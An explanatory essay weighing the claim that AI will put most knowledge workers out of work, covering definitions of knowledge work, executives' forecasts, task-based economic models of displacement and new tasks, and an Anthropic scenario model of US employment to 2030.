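# Would AI put most knowledge workers out of work? The argument, the evidence so far and what would settle it

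## What the claim says and what would have to happen for it to be true

Technological unemployment is joblessness caused by machines taking over people's work. For most of the past two centuries, the argument about it concerned farms, mills and factories. It now concerns offices too, because general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, can write text and computer code, read documents and answer customers. Companies also sell versions of these models, called agents, that carry out tasks with several steps without a person directing each one. Since 2025, some heads of AI companies have predicted that a large share of office workers will lose their jobs to AI within a few years. The strongest form of this prediction is that AI will put most knowledge workers out of work.

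How plausible the claim is depends a good deal on what its terms mean. "Knowledge worker" can cover two-fifths of American workers or more than three-fifths, and "out of work" can mean at least three things, only one of which is mass joblessness.

### Who counts as a knowledge worker

Broadly defined, knowledge workers are people in management, professional, sales and office occupations. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, uses this definition, though it mostly uses the term "cognitive" workers. They made up 62.4% of US employment in 2025, which comes to 101.9 million people out of 163.5 million in the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' job counts.

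This oddly mixed group includes programmers, accountants and paralegals, but also 10.4 million nurses, doctors and other health practitioners, 9.5 million people in education and libraries, and 14.2 million in sales, many of whom work in shops. A language model can write up a nurse's notes, but nursing also includes physical work it cannot do, such as turning a patient over in bed.

Excluding health care, education, social services and sales leaves 65.1 million people, or 39.8% of the employed. This is the group most readers probably picture, including managers, analysts, engineers, lawyers, designers and clerks. If AI eliminated 33 million desk jobs, that would be just over half of this narrow group but only a third of the broad one, so the claim that "most" lost their jobs would be true under the narrow definition and false under the broad one.

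### Tasks, jobs and what AI does to them

Economists who study automation treat a job as a bundle of tasks, such as reviewing a contract or taking a patient's history. The distinction between tasks and jobs matters because AI takes over work one task at a time. A model that reviews contracts well does not by itself replace a lawyer, who also negotiates, advises and appears in court. In November 2026, Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* summarized the view of many economists that AI may take over many tasks within jobs, but perhaps not the jobs themselves.

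AI can automate a task, doing it in place of a worker, or augment it, helping a worker do it faster or better. A firm has automated lease review if its software reads every incoming lease and files a summary that nobody checks. If a paralegal asks a chatbot to flag odd clauses and then reads the lease anyway, AI has augmented the review.

Exposure is an estimate, made by people or models, of the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. A highly exposed occupation might lose no jobs, because exposure includes tasks that AI would only speed up. Exposure also doesn't show whether anyone is using AI, so researchers look at adoption, which is how often people use AI for the tasks it can do. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, combined the two into "observed exposure", the share of an occupation's tasks on which people already use AI at work. They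 used data on Claude usage and gave half weight to tasks where Claude only assists.

Angelo (2026) reported in *Anthropic just mapped out which jobs AI could potentially replace* that language models could in principle handle 94% of the tasks of computer and mathematical workers, but Claude covered only 33% of them in recorded professional use. Across all knowledge occupations on the broad definition, observed exposure averaged 22% in late 2025, against 1% in other occupations. This measure underestimates overall AI use because Claude is one of several assistants and tasks it is rarely used for count as zero.

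### Three meanings of "out of work"

The prediction that AI will put most knowledge workers out of work could mean that most knowledge jobs will disappear, that most people who now hold those jobs will lose them, or that most of those people will have no job at all for a long time. Economists use "displacement" for the loss of tasks or jobs to a technology, whether or not the worker finds another job, so the word fits the first two meanings without implying the third.

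Suppose a town's only knowledge workers are 100 insurance clerks. Over three years their employers hand most claims to AI and dismiss 60 of them. Within a year, 42 of the 60 find other work, in a nursing home, a building firm or a garden center. Ten retire early, and eight are still looking years later. Most of the town's knowledge jobs are gone and most of its knowledge workers have lost their jobs, but only eight of the 100 are unemployed long-term.

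The number of jobs that disappear can also differ from the number of people who lose one. If the employers had not replaced clerks who left, the same 60 jobs would have disappeared without a single dismissal, and the harm would have fallen on young people who never got hired. If they had dismissed 60 clerks and hired 60 people with other skills, most clerks would have lost their jobs while the number of knowledge jobs stayed the same.

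Something like the town's story has happened across the United States. Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that about 90% of Americans lived on farms some 250 years ago, and that the figure is now in the low single digits. As farm work nearly disappeared, the descendants of farmers moved to factories and then to offices.

AI could do workers a great deal of damage without making most of them jobless. In the studies that Korinek and colleagues draw on, displaced workers who find new jobs earn 10 to 20% less, with the losses concentrated among those who change occupation. *Five misunderstandings about AI's labor impacts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that a spike in unemployment may only reflect people moving between sectors, and that where there is little public support people may go on working even for very low wages. These are reasons not to rely on the unemployment rate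 alone.

Lasting joblessness for most knowledge workers would affect at least half of the broad group, or 51 million people. If all of them were looking for work, on top of those already looking, about a third of the US labor force would be unemployed, compared with 4.2% in June 2026.

### Who has predicted what

The best-known prediction came in May 2025 from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In an interview reported in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, which means by May 2030 at the latest.

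Amodei spoke of half of entry-level white-collar jobs, which are only part of white-collar work, so his prediction does not cover most knowledge workers. Unemployment of 20% would not put most of them out of work either. It would mean about 34 million unemployed Americans, some 27 million more than in mid-2026. Even if all of the additional 27 million were knowledge workers, they would make up about a quarter of the broad group, or two-fifths of the narrow one.

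Amodei repeated the prediction in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, and corrected a misreading of it by agreeing that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet. The essay goes further than the interview about the long run. Amodei describes AI as a "general labor substitute for humans" and suspects that it will be technically able to do most or all jobs in much less than five years. He expects the job losses to come later because companies take time to adopt new technology.

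By May 2026, Amodei was instead saying that if AI automates 90% of a job, people do the remaining 10% and that part expands to fill their time. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, reported these remarks from a press briefing. The argument is a version of the Jevons paradox, named after the nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Amodei's January essay had already applied the same reasoning to farmers, but as a stage that eventually ends. At the briefing he also said that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and might strain the economy in unusual ways. A month later he returned to his warning in a new policy essay, quoted in Business Today (2026), writing that "significant enduring job loss" may be an intrinsic property of the technology and that everyone should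 try to minimize or prevent it. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026), published the same month, makes the same point with the caveat "though we cannot say how much".

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, gave a much shorter deadline, but for tasks rather than jobs. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*, he told the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that AI would fully automate most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff within 12 to 18 months. This often reached the public as a claim about jobs. Angelo, for instance, paraphrased it as most professional work being replaced. Suleyman made the distinction himself in June. Okemwa (2026), in *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks*, reported that he expected AI to automate mundane tasks but not to take over white-collar jobs within 18 months.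 Mousicos (2026), in *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative*, counted him as the latest of several AI leaders to retreat in this way.

The most direct counterweight to Amodei's prediction comes from Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics and co-author of the observed-exposure study, who wrote in July 2026 that "we don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*, reports that unemployment had not risen among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that Claude automates, compared with other workers, and that McCrory did not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher within a year. He did see softer hiring of young workers in exposed jobs, which is where Amodei's prediction would show up first. McCrory's view does not contradict that prediction, which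 runs to 2030. His findings are strong evidence against mass displacement being under way by mid-2026, but much weaker evidence against its arriving in 2029.

In September, McCrory and his co-authors published scenarios to 2030. Even in the bleakest, white-collar employment falls by a little over 20%, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). The researchers attach no probability to that scenario.

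All of these people work for companies that sell AI, which gives them reasons to make both dramatic and reassuring forecasts. A forecast that AI will soon do a lawyer's work is also an advertisement to law firms. Amodei gave his 2025 interview after a day on stage promoting Anthropic's models, and he acknowledged that critics accuse him of hype. But a company facing regulators and an anxious public also gains from sounding reassuring. Lichtenberg raised that as one explanation for the softer tone of May 2026. The other was that Amodei had changed his mind. Outsiders can't know the forecasters' motives, which is a reason to give these forecasts little weight as evidence and to look instead at what would have to happen for them to come true.

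### The chain of conditions

For most knowledge workers to end up without work, six things would have to hold more or less together.

1. AI can do the tasks, reliably and cheaply enough. The relevant cost includes someone's time to catch errors. McCrory points out that in the government's catalog of occupations there is not one whose tasks Claude handles in full, and he calls the models' abilities "stubbornly jagged". Amodei replies, in effect, that the jagged edges do not last: developers collect examples of what a model does badly and train the next one on them, often closing the gap within months.

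2. Firms adopt it. Massenkoff and McCrory give the example of authorizing drug refills, a task that a language model could do and that they had not observed Claude doing. Laws, missing software connections and the need for human review all slow adoption. Amodei accepts that some firms will take years, but expects startups with few employees to overtake the slow ones.

3. AI replaces workers instead of assisting them. About half of the use of Claude's chat service already looks like automation, in that a person hands over a task and the model carries it out. But the person who handed it over still has a job. McCrory notes that users with more expertise in their field succeed more often with Claude and recover better from its mistakes, which is not what one would expect if the expertise had become superfluous.

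4. Demand does not grow enough to keep the workers. If AI makes a lawyer ten times as productive, the same number of lawyers stay busy only if clients buy ten times as much legal work. How much more people buy when a price falls is the elasticity of demand, and it differs greatly between products.

5. Few new tasks appear. Technologies have often created work that did not exist before, which economists call reinstatement. Amodei's main reason for expecting less of it this time is breadth: a threshing machine could not do the factory jobs that farm workers moved into, but AI with general cognitive ability may be good at the new office jobs too.

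6. Other work is scarce or hard to enter. A software engineer cannot easily become an electrician. In US data for 2010–19, only about 10% of unemployed managers and professionals who found a job found it outside knowledge work, against 28% of sales and office workers. Amodei adds that a law graduate could once have turned to finance or consulting, and that AI may disrupt all of these at once.

Most knowledge jobs could disappear without other work becoming scarce, as in the town with the insurance clerks. The people who lost those jobs would stay unemployed only if it did.

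The conditions about ability, adoption and replacement multiply, so the outcome is very sensitive to the numbers. If AI can do 80% of knowledge work, firms use it for 60% of that work, and it does the task without a worker in 75% of those cases, AI takes over 36% of the work. The same output then needs 64% as many people, and if customers respond to lower prices by buying 56% more, employment does not fall. The three figures are unlikely to move independently, because a more reliable model is more attractive to adopt and needs less supervision. If all three reached 90%, AI would do 73% of the work, and customers would have to buy about 3.7 times as much to keep everyone employed.

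## How automating tasks can remove, change or create jobs

When AI takes over 36% of the work in an occupation, employment in it does not necessarily fall by 36%, because employers may sell more, give the remaining staff different work or hire people for new tasks. Economists have modeled each of these responses, and in all the models people keep some tasks that machines cannot do, or cannot do as cheaply. The argument for mass joblessness is that AI will eventually leave no such tasks.

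### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Most current work starts from a framework by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. Producing anything takes a set of tasks, and each task goes either to labor or to capital, which includes machines and software. Automation moves tasks from labor to capital, and this displacement effect reduces the demand for workers (*Automation and New Tasks*, 2019). Two other effects increase it. The productivity effect occurs because automation makes the product cheaper, so customers buy more of it and more workers are needed for the tasks that people still do. The reinstatement effect occurs when new tasks appear at which people have an advantage over machines.

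Suppose an insurer employs 100 people to handle claims, and AI takes over tasks that used to fill the time of 30 of them. The insurer cuts its prices and sells 10% more policies, so it needs 77 people for the remaining tasks instead of 70. It also hires 15 people to hear appeals against the AI's decisions, a task that did not exist before, which brings employment to 92. If the same AI had cost nearly as much as the 30 people it replaced, the insurer could not have cut its prices, and employment would have ended at 85. So a technology that is only slightly cheaper than people can reduce employment more than one that is much cheaper, at least while plenty of tasks remain for people to do.

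The three effects need not balance, and the balance was already shifting against workers before language models existed. Acemoglu and Restrepo found in industry data that employment had grown more slowly in the three decades before their study because displacement had sped up, especially in manufacturing, while fewer new tasks arrived and productivity grew less than before.

Over longer periods, new tasks have created a large share of jobs. According to *Beyond Job Displacement*, an essay by the MIT researchers Autor and Thompson, about 60% of American workers in 2018 had specialties that did not exist in 1940. US statistical agencies did not recognize web designers before 1990 or data scientists before 2018. But the new jobs usually go to different people. Factory workers who lost their jobs to machines rarely became programmers, and in the Industrial Revolution working-class living standards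 took five decades to begin rising, which is too long to help someone laid off at 45.

### How much more customers buy

The size of the productivity effect depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls. Suppose 100 people prepare tax returns and AI halves the labor each return needs. If customers buy the same number of returns as before, 50 preparers remain. If they buy twice as many, all 100 keep their jobs, and if they buy three times as many, employment rises to 150.

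Whether sales double depends partly on how far the price falls. It falls by less than the labor does because the cost also includes rent and other expenses. An elasticity of demand of 2 means that a 1% price cut raises purchases by roughly 2%. If wages are the whole cost and the firm passes on all of the saving, halving the labor halves the price, and an elasticity of 1 is enough to double sales. If wages are 60% of the cost, the price falls by only 30%, and doubling sales takes an elasticity of almost 2.

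| Sales after AI halves the labor needed | Jobs, starting from 100 | Elasticity required if wages are the whole cost | Elasticity required if wages are 60% of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Double | 100 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Triple | 150 | 1.6 | 3.1 |

These figures assume that the AI is free and that the elasticity stays the same as the price falls. An elasticity of 2 is hard to believe for tax returns, because most people need only one a year. It is more plausible for software, because many businesses could use programs that are too expensive to have written today.

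In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the University of Toronto economist Joshua Gans writes that a better service, like a lower price, may attract people who previously went without it, and gives the example of the bank tellers who kept their jobs after cash machines arrived. Customers who spend less on one service also have more to spend on others. That creates jobs too, but they may well be in a different line of work, as when a tax preparer's former customers spend the money at a restaurant.

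### Bottlenecks

The tax return calculation counts an hour saved as an hour the firm no longer has to pay for. In many jobs, the worker would instead spend that hour on the rest of the work. Gans gives the example of a lawyer who stops reviewing routine documents and spends the time on strategy.

The idea goes back to the economist Michael Kremer, who in 1993 described production processes in which one failed step ruins the whole product. He named his model after the O-ring, the part whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In such a process, making one step more reliable makes every other step more valuable. David Autor applied this idea to automation in 2015, writing that "tasks that cannot be substituted by automation are generally complemented by it" (reprinted in *Artificial Intelligence and work*, 2022).

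In *O-Ring Automation*, a working paper from January 2026, Gans and Goldfarb model a worker with a fixed amount of time. The quality of each task depends on how much time the worker spends on it, and the qualities of all the tasks are multiplied together. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for each of the others and does them better. They call this the focus mechanism.

Suppose a worker has ten hours for five tasks, the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and the value of the result is the five qualities multiplied together. Spending two hours on each task gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32. If a machine takes over one task and does it with a quality of 1, half as well as the worker did, the worker has 2.5 hours for each of the other four. The result rises to about 39, because the extra time on those four tasks more than makes up for the machine's poorer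 work.

As machines take over more tasks, the quality needed to justify automating the next one rises. If machines are equally good at all five tasks and cost nothing, a quality of about 0.8 is enough to justify automating one task. Automating a fourth requires a quality of 2.5, and automating the fifth requires 10, because the worker could otherwise spend all ten hours on that task.

Few real tasks improve in proportion to the time spent on them. A lawyer who spends ten hours on a clause instead of two will not write it five times as well, and once extra time stops helping, the firm can manage with fewer lawyers. Still, the numerical example shows how pay can rise as machines take over more of a job, and why Gans and Goldfarb think measures of exposure overstate job losses. It also shows that these gains can end abruptly, since the worker's contribution falls from its peak to zero when the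 machine reaches a quality of 10.

Because automating one task changes the benefit of automating the others, firms may do nothing for a while and then adopt several tools at once. They may also change which tasks each job includes. Gans writes that if AI reads a hospital's scans, the hospital could have radiologists talk to other doctors and supervise the AI, or it could split this work between two kinds of specialist. A study that treated "radiologist" as a fixed list of tasks would miss much of the effect on the people who do this work.

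Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They call tasks "weak links" when having more of one does not make up for a lack of another. They measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When σ is below 1, total output stays finite even with an unlimited supply of some tasks, because the scarce tasks limit it. If machines did an unlimited amount of a set of tasks that now makes up a share s of GDP, GDP would grow by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

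Jones and Tonetti put σ at 0.3 and assume that cognitive labor accounts for a third of GDP. Unlimited automation of all that work would then raise GDP by only about 18%. The result is very sensitive to σ, with a gain of 50% at 0.5 and 238% at 0.75. These estimates also leave out anything the displaced workers would produce elsewhere. The best evidence for a low σ is probably what happened to computers. Computing power has grown enormously, but it has become so cheap that the share of US business income going to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%.

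If the same happened to everything AI can do, income would shift toward the tasks that only people can do. In one of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, machines never learn to do 3% of tasks, and the share of income going to capital eventually falls to zero. In another, machines learn to do every task, and all income eventually goes to capital. When they calibrate the model to the history of the US private sector, economic growth in the two simulations is indistinguishable for about 75 years, so it would be hard to tell from growth figures which outcome was coming.

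Weak links protect workers in general, but not necessarily the people who hold knowledge jobs now. In the 18% calculation, AI has taken over every cognitive task, and the gains go to whoever supplies the other two-thirds of GDP. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that automating 75% of the tasks in a job can raise wages, as with radiologists, who do much more than read scans. Uber drivers' pay would fall, because a self-driving car does the whole job.

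### Simple tasks and expert tasks

The effect also depends on which of an occupation's tasks a machine takes over. Forty years ago, accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did rule-based office work, and computers later took over much of it. Since then, accounting clerks' wages have risen 39% and their numbers have fallen 32%, while inventory clerks' wages have fallen 13% and their numbers have grown 175%.

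Autor and Thompson explain the difference by how much training the automated tasks required. Accounting software took over the easy tasks, such as filing and basic arithmetic, and left clerks with difficult reconciliations. Fewer people could do the remaining work, and those who could earned more. In warehouses, scanners and inventory systems took over the hard tasks, tracking and pricing, and left counting and stocking. If 50 people in a town can price stock by hand and 1,000 can count boxes, a scanner that does the pricing raises the number of possible inventory clerks from 50 to 1,000, so an employer no longer has to pay extra to get one.

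The pattern holds beyond these two jobs. Autor and Thompson tracked 303 US occupations from 1980 to 2018 and estimated how expert each task was from the vocabulary of its description, assuming that specialized words indicate specialized knowledge. When the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, a large but not extraordinary change, wages rose by 18% and employment tended to fall. These are correlations, and other things changed over the same period. The boom in online shopping must account for a good part of the growth in inventory clerks, since Amazon alone became the country's second-largest private employer. The trend in an occupation can also reverse. Amazon now wants robots to do much of the physical work in its warehouses, which could leave fewer, more technical and better-paid jobs.

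The same AI tool may therefore be good for some members of a profession and bad for others. Routine code is the inexpert part of a senior software engineer's job, so losing it leaves more time for design, but writing that code was the junior engineer's expertise. Autor and Thompson expect entry-level pay to fall but think the number of people entering the field might grow, because it would be open to people who know what they want to build but have little technical training. So far, Anthropic's McCrory has reported softer hiring of young workers, which does not look like growth. In medicine, AI that diagnoses well could lower doctors' pay and raise nurse practitioners' pay, if the law lets nurse practitioners take on the work.

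These changes don't eliminate an occupation, but they mean that the number of jobs can hold steady or grow while pay falls, or shrink while pay rises, and that many people could be forced out of a profession that is doing well.

### The argument that this time differs

More demand for legal work keeps lawyers busy only if the extra work needs lawyers. Amodei expects few new jobs for people because a general AI may be good at those jobs too, and this reasoning applies equally to extra demand for existing work. A Carnegie Endowment paper describes a group it calls "the alarmed", who expect AI to replace a large portion of white-collar labor within about a decade. Many of them probably reason in a similar way.

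Earlier computers could only do tasks for which a programmer could spell out every step, and people cannot spell out how they do much of what they do. For example, nobody can write down the rules for recognizing a friend in a baby photograph. Autor and Thompson think AI has arguably overcome this obstacle because it learns from examples. They remain confident that most adults in 2030 will work in jobs much like today's, but they are less sure about 2040 and 2050.

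Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, break work down into "atomistic" tasks, which are far smaller than the duties in a job description. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling theories, decoding students' questions and reading their faces. They argue that at this level innovation creates no new tasks and only recombines old ones. Prompt engineering, the job of writing good instructions for AI models, consists of deciding what one wants, drafting a request, reading the answer and judging it, all of which people did before AI models existed.

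Autor and Thompson take the opposite view. They argue that jobs such as data scientist require knowledge that nobody had before, so they are not remixes of older jobs. Both views could be right, since a new field can take years to learn and still consist of mental steps that AI can already carry out. The effect on employment depends on whether people or AI get good at the new work first, and how long that lead lasts. In chess and Go, teams of a person and a program beat both people and programs playing alone for a short period, after which human help no longer improved the programs' play.

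Korinek and Suh turn the argument into a model of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task humans can. They rank tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the amount of computation a machine needs to do them. In the model, machines can do every task below a complexity threshold that rises exponentially over time.

At first, automation in this model raises wages, much as in the bottleneck models, because machines take the simple tasks and workers concentrate on the rest, which production cannot do without. But as the same number of workers crowds into fewer human-only tasks, further automation eventually lowers wages. Wages bottom out when machines can do a share K/(K + L) of all tasks, where L is the amount of work the labor force can do and K is the amount that the existing machines and other capital can do. If K is ten times L,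 that share is 10/11, or 91%. Beyond it, there are too few human-only tasks to occupy everyone, so some people have to do work that machines also do, and nobody will pay them more than the machine costs. Since workers can switch between tasks, nobody else earns more than that either.

The drop in wages can be steep. In Korinek and Suh's example with ten times as much capital as labor and tasks that substitute very poorly for one another, wages rise until machines do about 83% of tasks. By the time machines do 91%, wages have fallen about 85% from their peak, back to their level before any automation. This seriously qualifies the bottleneck models, because machines still can't do 9% of tasks at that point.

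More capital postpones the fall. If K were 100 times L, wages would not reach the bottom until machines could do 99% of tasks. Wages therefore depend on how fast automation uses up human-only tasks compared with how fast investment makes labor scarcer relative to capital. The parameter values in Korinek and Suh's simulations imply two limits when there is an endless supply of harder tasks. As long as machines take over less than 9% of the remaining human tasks each year, faster automation means faster wage growth. Between 9% and 18%, wages still grow, but faster automation slows their growth. Above 18%, wages collapse and stay down. The exact limits are doubtful because they imply that wage growth peaks at 18% a year, far faster than any rich country has achieved. It is more credible that workers benefit from automation up to some speed and lose beyond a higher one.

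If the supply of harder tasks is not endless, no amount of investment helps. Korinek and Suh's reason for thinking that it might end is that the human brain can do only a finite amount of computation, which puts an upper limit on how complex a human task can be. Once machines pass that limit, wages collapse whatever people save. They simulate four cases:

| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
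|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Each year, another 1% of the tasks that remain, without end | They rise about as fast as output, roughly 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within five years | They collapse after about three years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks within a few years, but never a long tail of hard ones | They collapse, then recover from about year nine |

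Korinek and Suh's "bout of automation" scenario is the closest to a world in which AI learns to do most desk work but not everything else. Wages recover in that scenario, but in the hard tasks that remain, which may not be office work. When Korinek and Suh let workers differ in skill, a shrinking group at the top can earn ever more, while everyone else's pay falls to the cost of having a machine do the work.

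Economists do not know whether human tasks have an upper limit, and past data will not settle the question, so Jones and Tonetti simulate several possibilities. Some recent theory leans toward full automation. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models automation as dependent on data and finds that machines do every task in the very long run, however little data there is at the start and however unevenly it helps with different tasks. The model does not give a date. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) adds that labor income does not have to vanish as full automation approaches. It collapses only if human tasks disappear faster than better tools and other improvements raise the value of the remaining ones.

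Korinek and Suh's model has no unemployment because everyone works for whatever wage the market will pay, however low. In a real economy, a collapse in wages would probably cause unemployment, because many people would not or could not work for less than it costs to live, and minimum-wage laws would forbid employers to hire them at that wage.

### Reasons people might keep earning a living

One common reply is that AI could be better than people at everything and still leave them work, because computing power is limited. Its owners will use it where it earns most and leave other tasks to people. Economists call this comparative advantage. Suppose a server can produce either $1,000 worth of research or ten translations in an hour, while a human translator produces one translation. As long as every server is busy with research, moving one to translation for an hour gives up $1,000 of research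 for ten translations, or $100 each. An employer would therefore pay the translator up to $100 an hour, even though the server is ten times as fast.

If companies then build so many servers that an hour on one costs $5, a machine translation costs 50 cents, and the translator can earn no more than 50 cents an hour. Comparative advantage ensures that people have something to do, but it doesn't guarantee them a minimum wage. The reply works while computing power is scarce, and Korinek and Suh expect the scarcity to be temporary, because companies can build more. In their model, the owners of computing power earn very high returns at first, which attracts investment until the returns are ordinary. Wages fall early in the build-up and recover after machines have taken over all the newly automated work, provided that harder tasks remain.

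In Korinek and Suh's model, a permanent shortage of something that goes into machines, such as rare minerals, makes workers worse off. The shortage holds back the investment that keeps labor scarce. With a fixed supply of minerals that earns 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years, and after 25 years labor is no longer scarce, even though hard tasks never run out.

Another reply is that customers will want people to do some things even if machines could do them. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. Jones mentions art, music and sports. In theory this is the strongest reply, because such work does not have to be a large part of the economy. By the K/(K + L) rule, if capital could do 100 times as much as the workforce, human-only tasks would need to be only about 1% of the total to keep wages above the cost of a machine.

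But very few of today's knowledge workers have jobs like these. A company that pays for a spreadsheet wants the numbers to be right and rarely cares who typed them. Even if the economy had plenty of well-paid jobs for musicians and priests, most accountants would still have lost their accounting jobs. Nostalgic jobs might not last either. If AI judges became demonstrably fairer than human ones, it would be hard to defend letting human judges decide whether people go free, and people might be unable to tell a good enough robot priest from a human one.

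A government could also reserve tasks for people by law. In Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, limits on automation that begin around year 14 keep wages growing indefinitely. The country gives up little output at first, but eventually it gives up almost all of what it could have produced.

Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing physical work for decades, such as rewiring old buildings, running kindergarten classrooms and looking after patients with dementia overnight. If their weak-link model is right, cheap cognitive work would make these jobs more valuable. But a large number of people might need them. The United States has about 62 million workers outside the broad group of knowledge occupations. If 33 million desk workers, about half of the narrow group, had to join them, over 50% more people would be competing for that work, and demand for it would have to grow by the same proportion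 to employ them all at the same pay. Many would also have few relevant skills. A data analyst's skills carry over best to jobs such as financial analysis and market research, which the same AI models can do.

This reply also depends on robots staying well behind office AI. Korinek and Suh think the progress behind today's AI models will probably affect non-routine manual work in a similar way. If robots lag by 30 years, a 40-year-old lawyer who retrains as an electrician can expect to work in the new trade until retirement, but if they lag by only five, the lawyer will have to look for work again soon after qualifying.

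## A model of the US economy to 2030, and how much automation would halve knowledge employment

How much AI will shrink knowledge employment depends on the size of several opposing effects, which theory alone cannot determine. Korinek and colleagues quantify those effects for the United States in a model that Anthropic's research institute published in September 2026. It splits the workforce into knowledge workers, on the broad definition, and everyone else. In the model, AI can do or speed up only knowledge work. The user chooses how capable AI will be in 2030 and how much people will use it, and the model calculates output, pay, employment and unemployment for each month until then.

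### Five inputs

The model counts work in instances. One review of one contract is an instance, so AI can do some instances of a task while people do the rest. Five numbers describe what AI does:

- The share of tasks affected, m, is the fraction of all work in the economy, weighted by wages, that AI can do or speed up. It was 14% in mid-2026 and cannot exceed 62.4%, the share of workers who do knowledge work.
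- Adoption, d, is the fraction of instances of those tasks for which people actually use AI. It was about 10% in mid-2026.
- The gain per use, a, measures how much cheaper AI makes an instance. It is a logarithm, so a gain of 0.45 means that the same money buys e^0.45, or 1.57, times as much work.
- The automation share, ψ (psi), is the fraction of instances done with AI in which no worker takes part.
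- The new-task ratio, ρ (rho), is the number of new tasks for knowledge workers that appear for every task AI automates.

Multiplying m by d gives the share of all work that people do with AI or hand over to it. In mid-2026 that share was 1.4% of the economy's work, or about 2% of knowledge work.

The starting values come from data on Claude use and Census Bureau surveys of firms. The values for 2030 are assumptions, although most have some basis in evidence. About half of Claude use in the chat service looks like automation, compared with about three-quarters when other software calls the model. Korinek and colleagues try both figures, along with 90% for a world in which agents account for most AI use. For new tasks they draw on Acemoglu and Restrepo's history of US industry, in which new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones from 1947 to 1987 and ran at about half that rate from 1987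 to 2017. The modest scenario continues the more recent rate. The extreme scenario assumes that AI creates no new tasks at all, which no historical period supports.

A sixth number, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5 in every scenario. At that value, if AI halves the cost of an audit by halving the accountant's time, customers buy about 40% more audits and the work takes about 30% fewer hours. Even pure augmentation therefore reduces knowledge employment in this model, which assumes that demand for all knowledge work responds weakly to price, as it does for tax returns, rather than strongly, as it does for software. Published estimates of the elasticity range from below 1 to above 1, and at any value above 1 augmentation would create knowledge jobs. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language guide to the model, some of the economists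 who read a draft doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all.

### Slow pay and hard job switching

The inputs determine how many knowledge workers employers will want once everyone has adjusted. The number of people out of work in the meantime depends on how fast pay falls and how hard it is to move into a different kind of job.

If AI takes over part of knowledge work, knowledge workers can all keep their jobs only if their pay falls. Employers rarely cut the pay of current staff, so Korinek and colleagues assume that each year pay moves only half of the remaining way to the level that would keep everyone employed. Until it reaches that level, employers want fewer knowledge workers than are available. They stop replacing those who leave, and if that is not enough, they lay people off. In normal times about 0.6% of employed knowledge workers leave their jobs each month, so employment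 can shrink by several percent a year without layoffs.

The other friction is the difficulty of moving out of knowledge work. In the model, looking for a job outside one's own group is only 17% as effective as looking inside it. That figure reproduces the US record for 2010–19, when one in seven unemployed people who found a job changed groups. It drops to 8% in the substantial scenario and 4% in the extreme one, because switching is presumably harder when many people try it at once. Employers outside knowledge work also need time to recruit. Each month, they advertise a tenth of the jobs they want to add in the modest scenario, a quarter in the substantial one and half in the extreme one.

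### The scenarios

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Inputs for 2030* | | | |
| Share of the economy's tasks affected (m) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Adoption (d) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain per use (a) | 0.30 (1.35 times) | 0.45 (1.57 times) | 0.80 (2.2 times) |
| Automation share (ψ) | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per automated task (ρ) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Share of knowledge work done with AI | 6% | 19% | 48% |
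| *Results at the start of 2030* | | | |
| Knowledge employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, knowledge workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Knowledge workers' pay, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers' pay, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
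| Labor share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In the substantial scenario, 622 of every 1,000 workers do knowledge work at the start, and by 2030 AI has displaced 25 of them. Of those, 18 have moved to other kinds of work and seven still need to. A 3.9% decline over three and a half years is far smaller than the normal flow of departures, so under the model's rules employers could achieve it entirely by not replacing people who leave. Unemployment among knowledge workers still rises by more than half, because people who leave a job find fewer openings.

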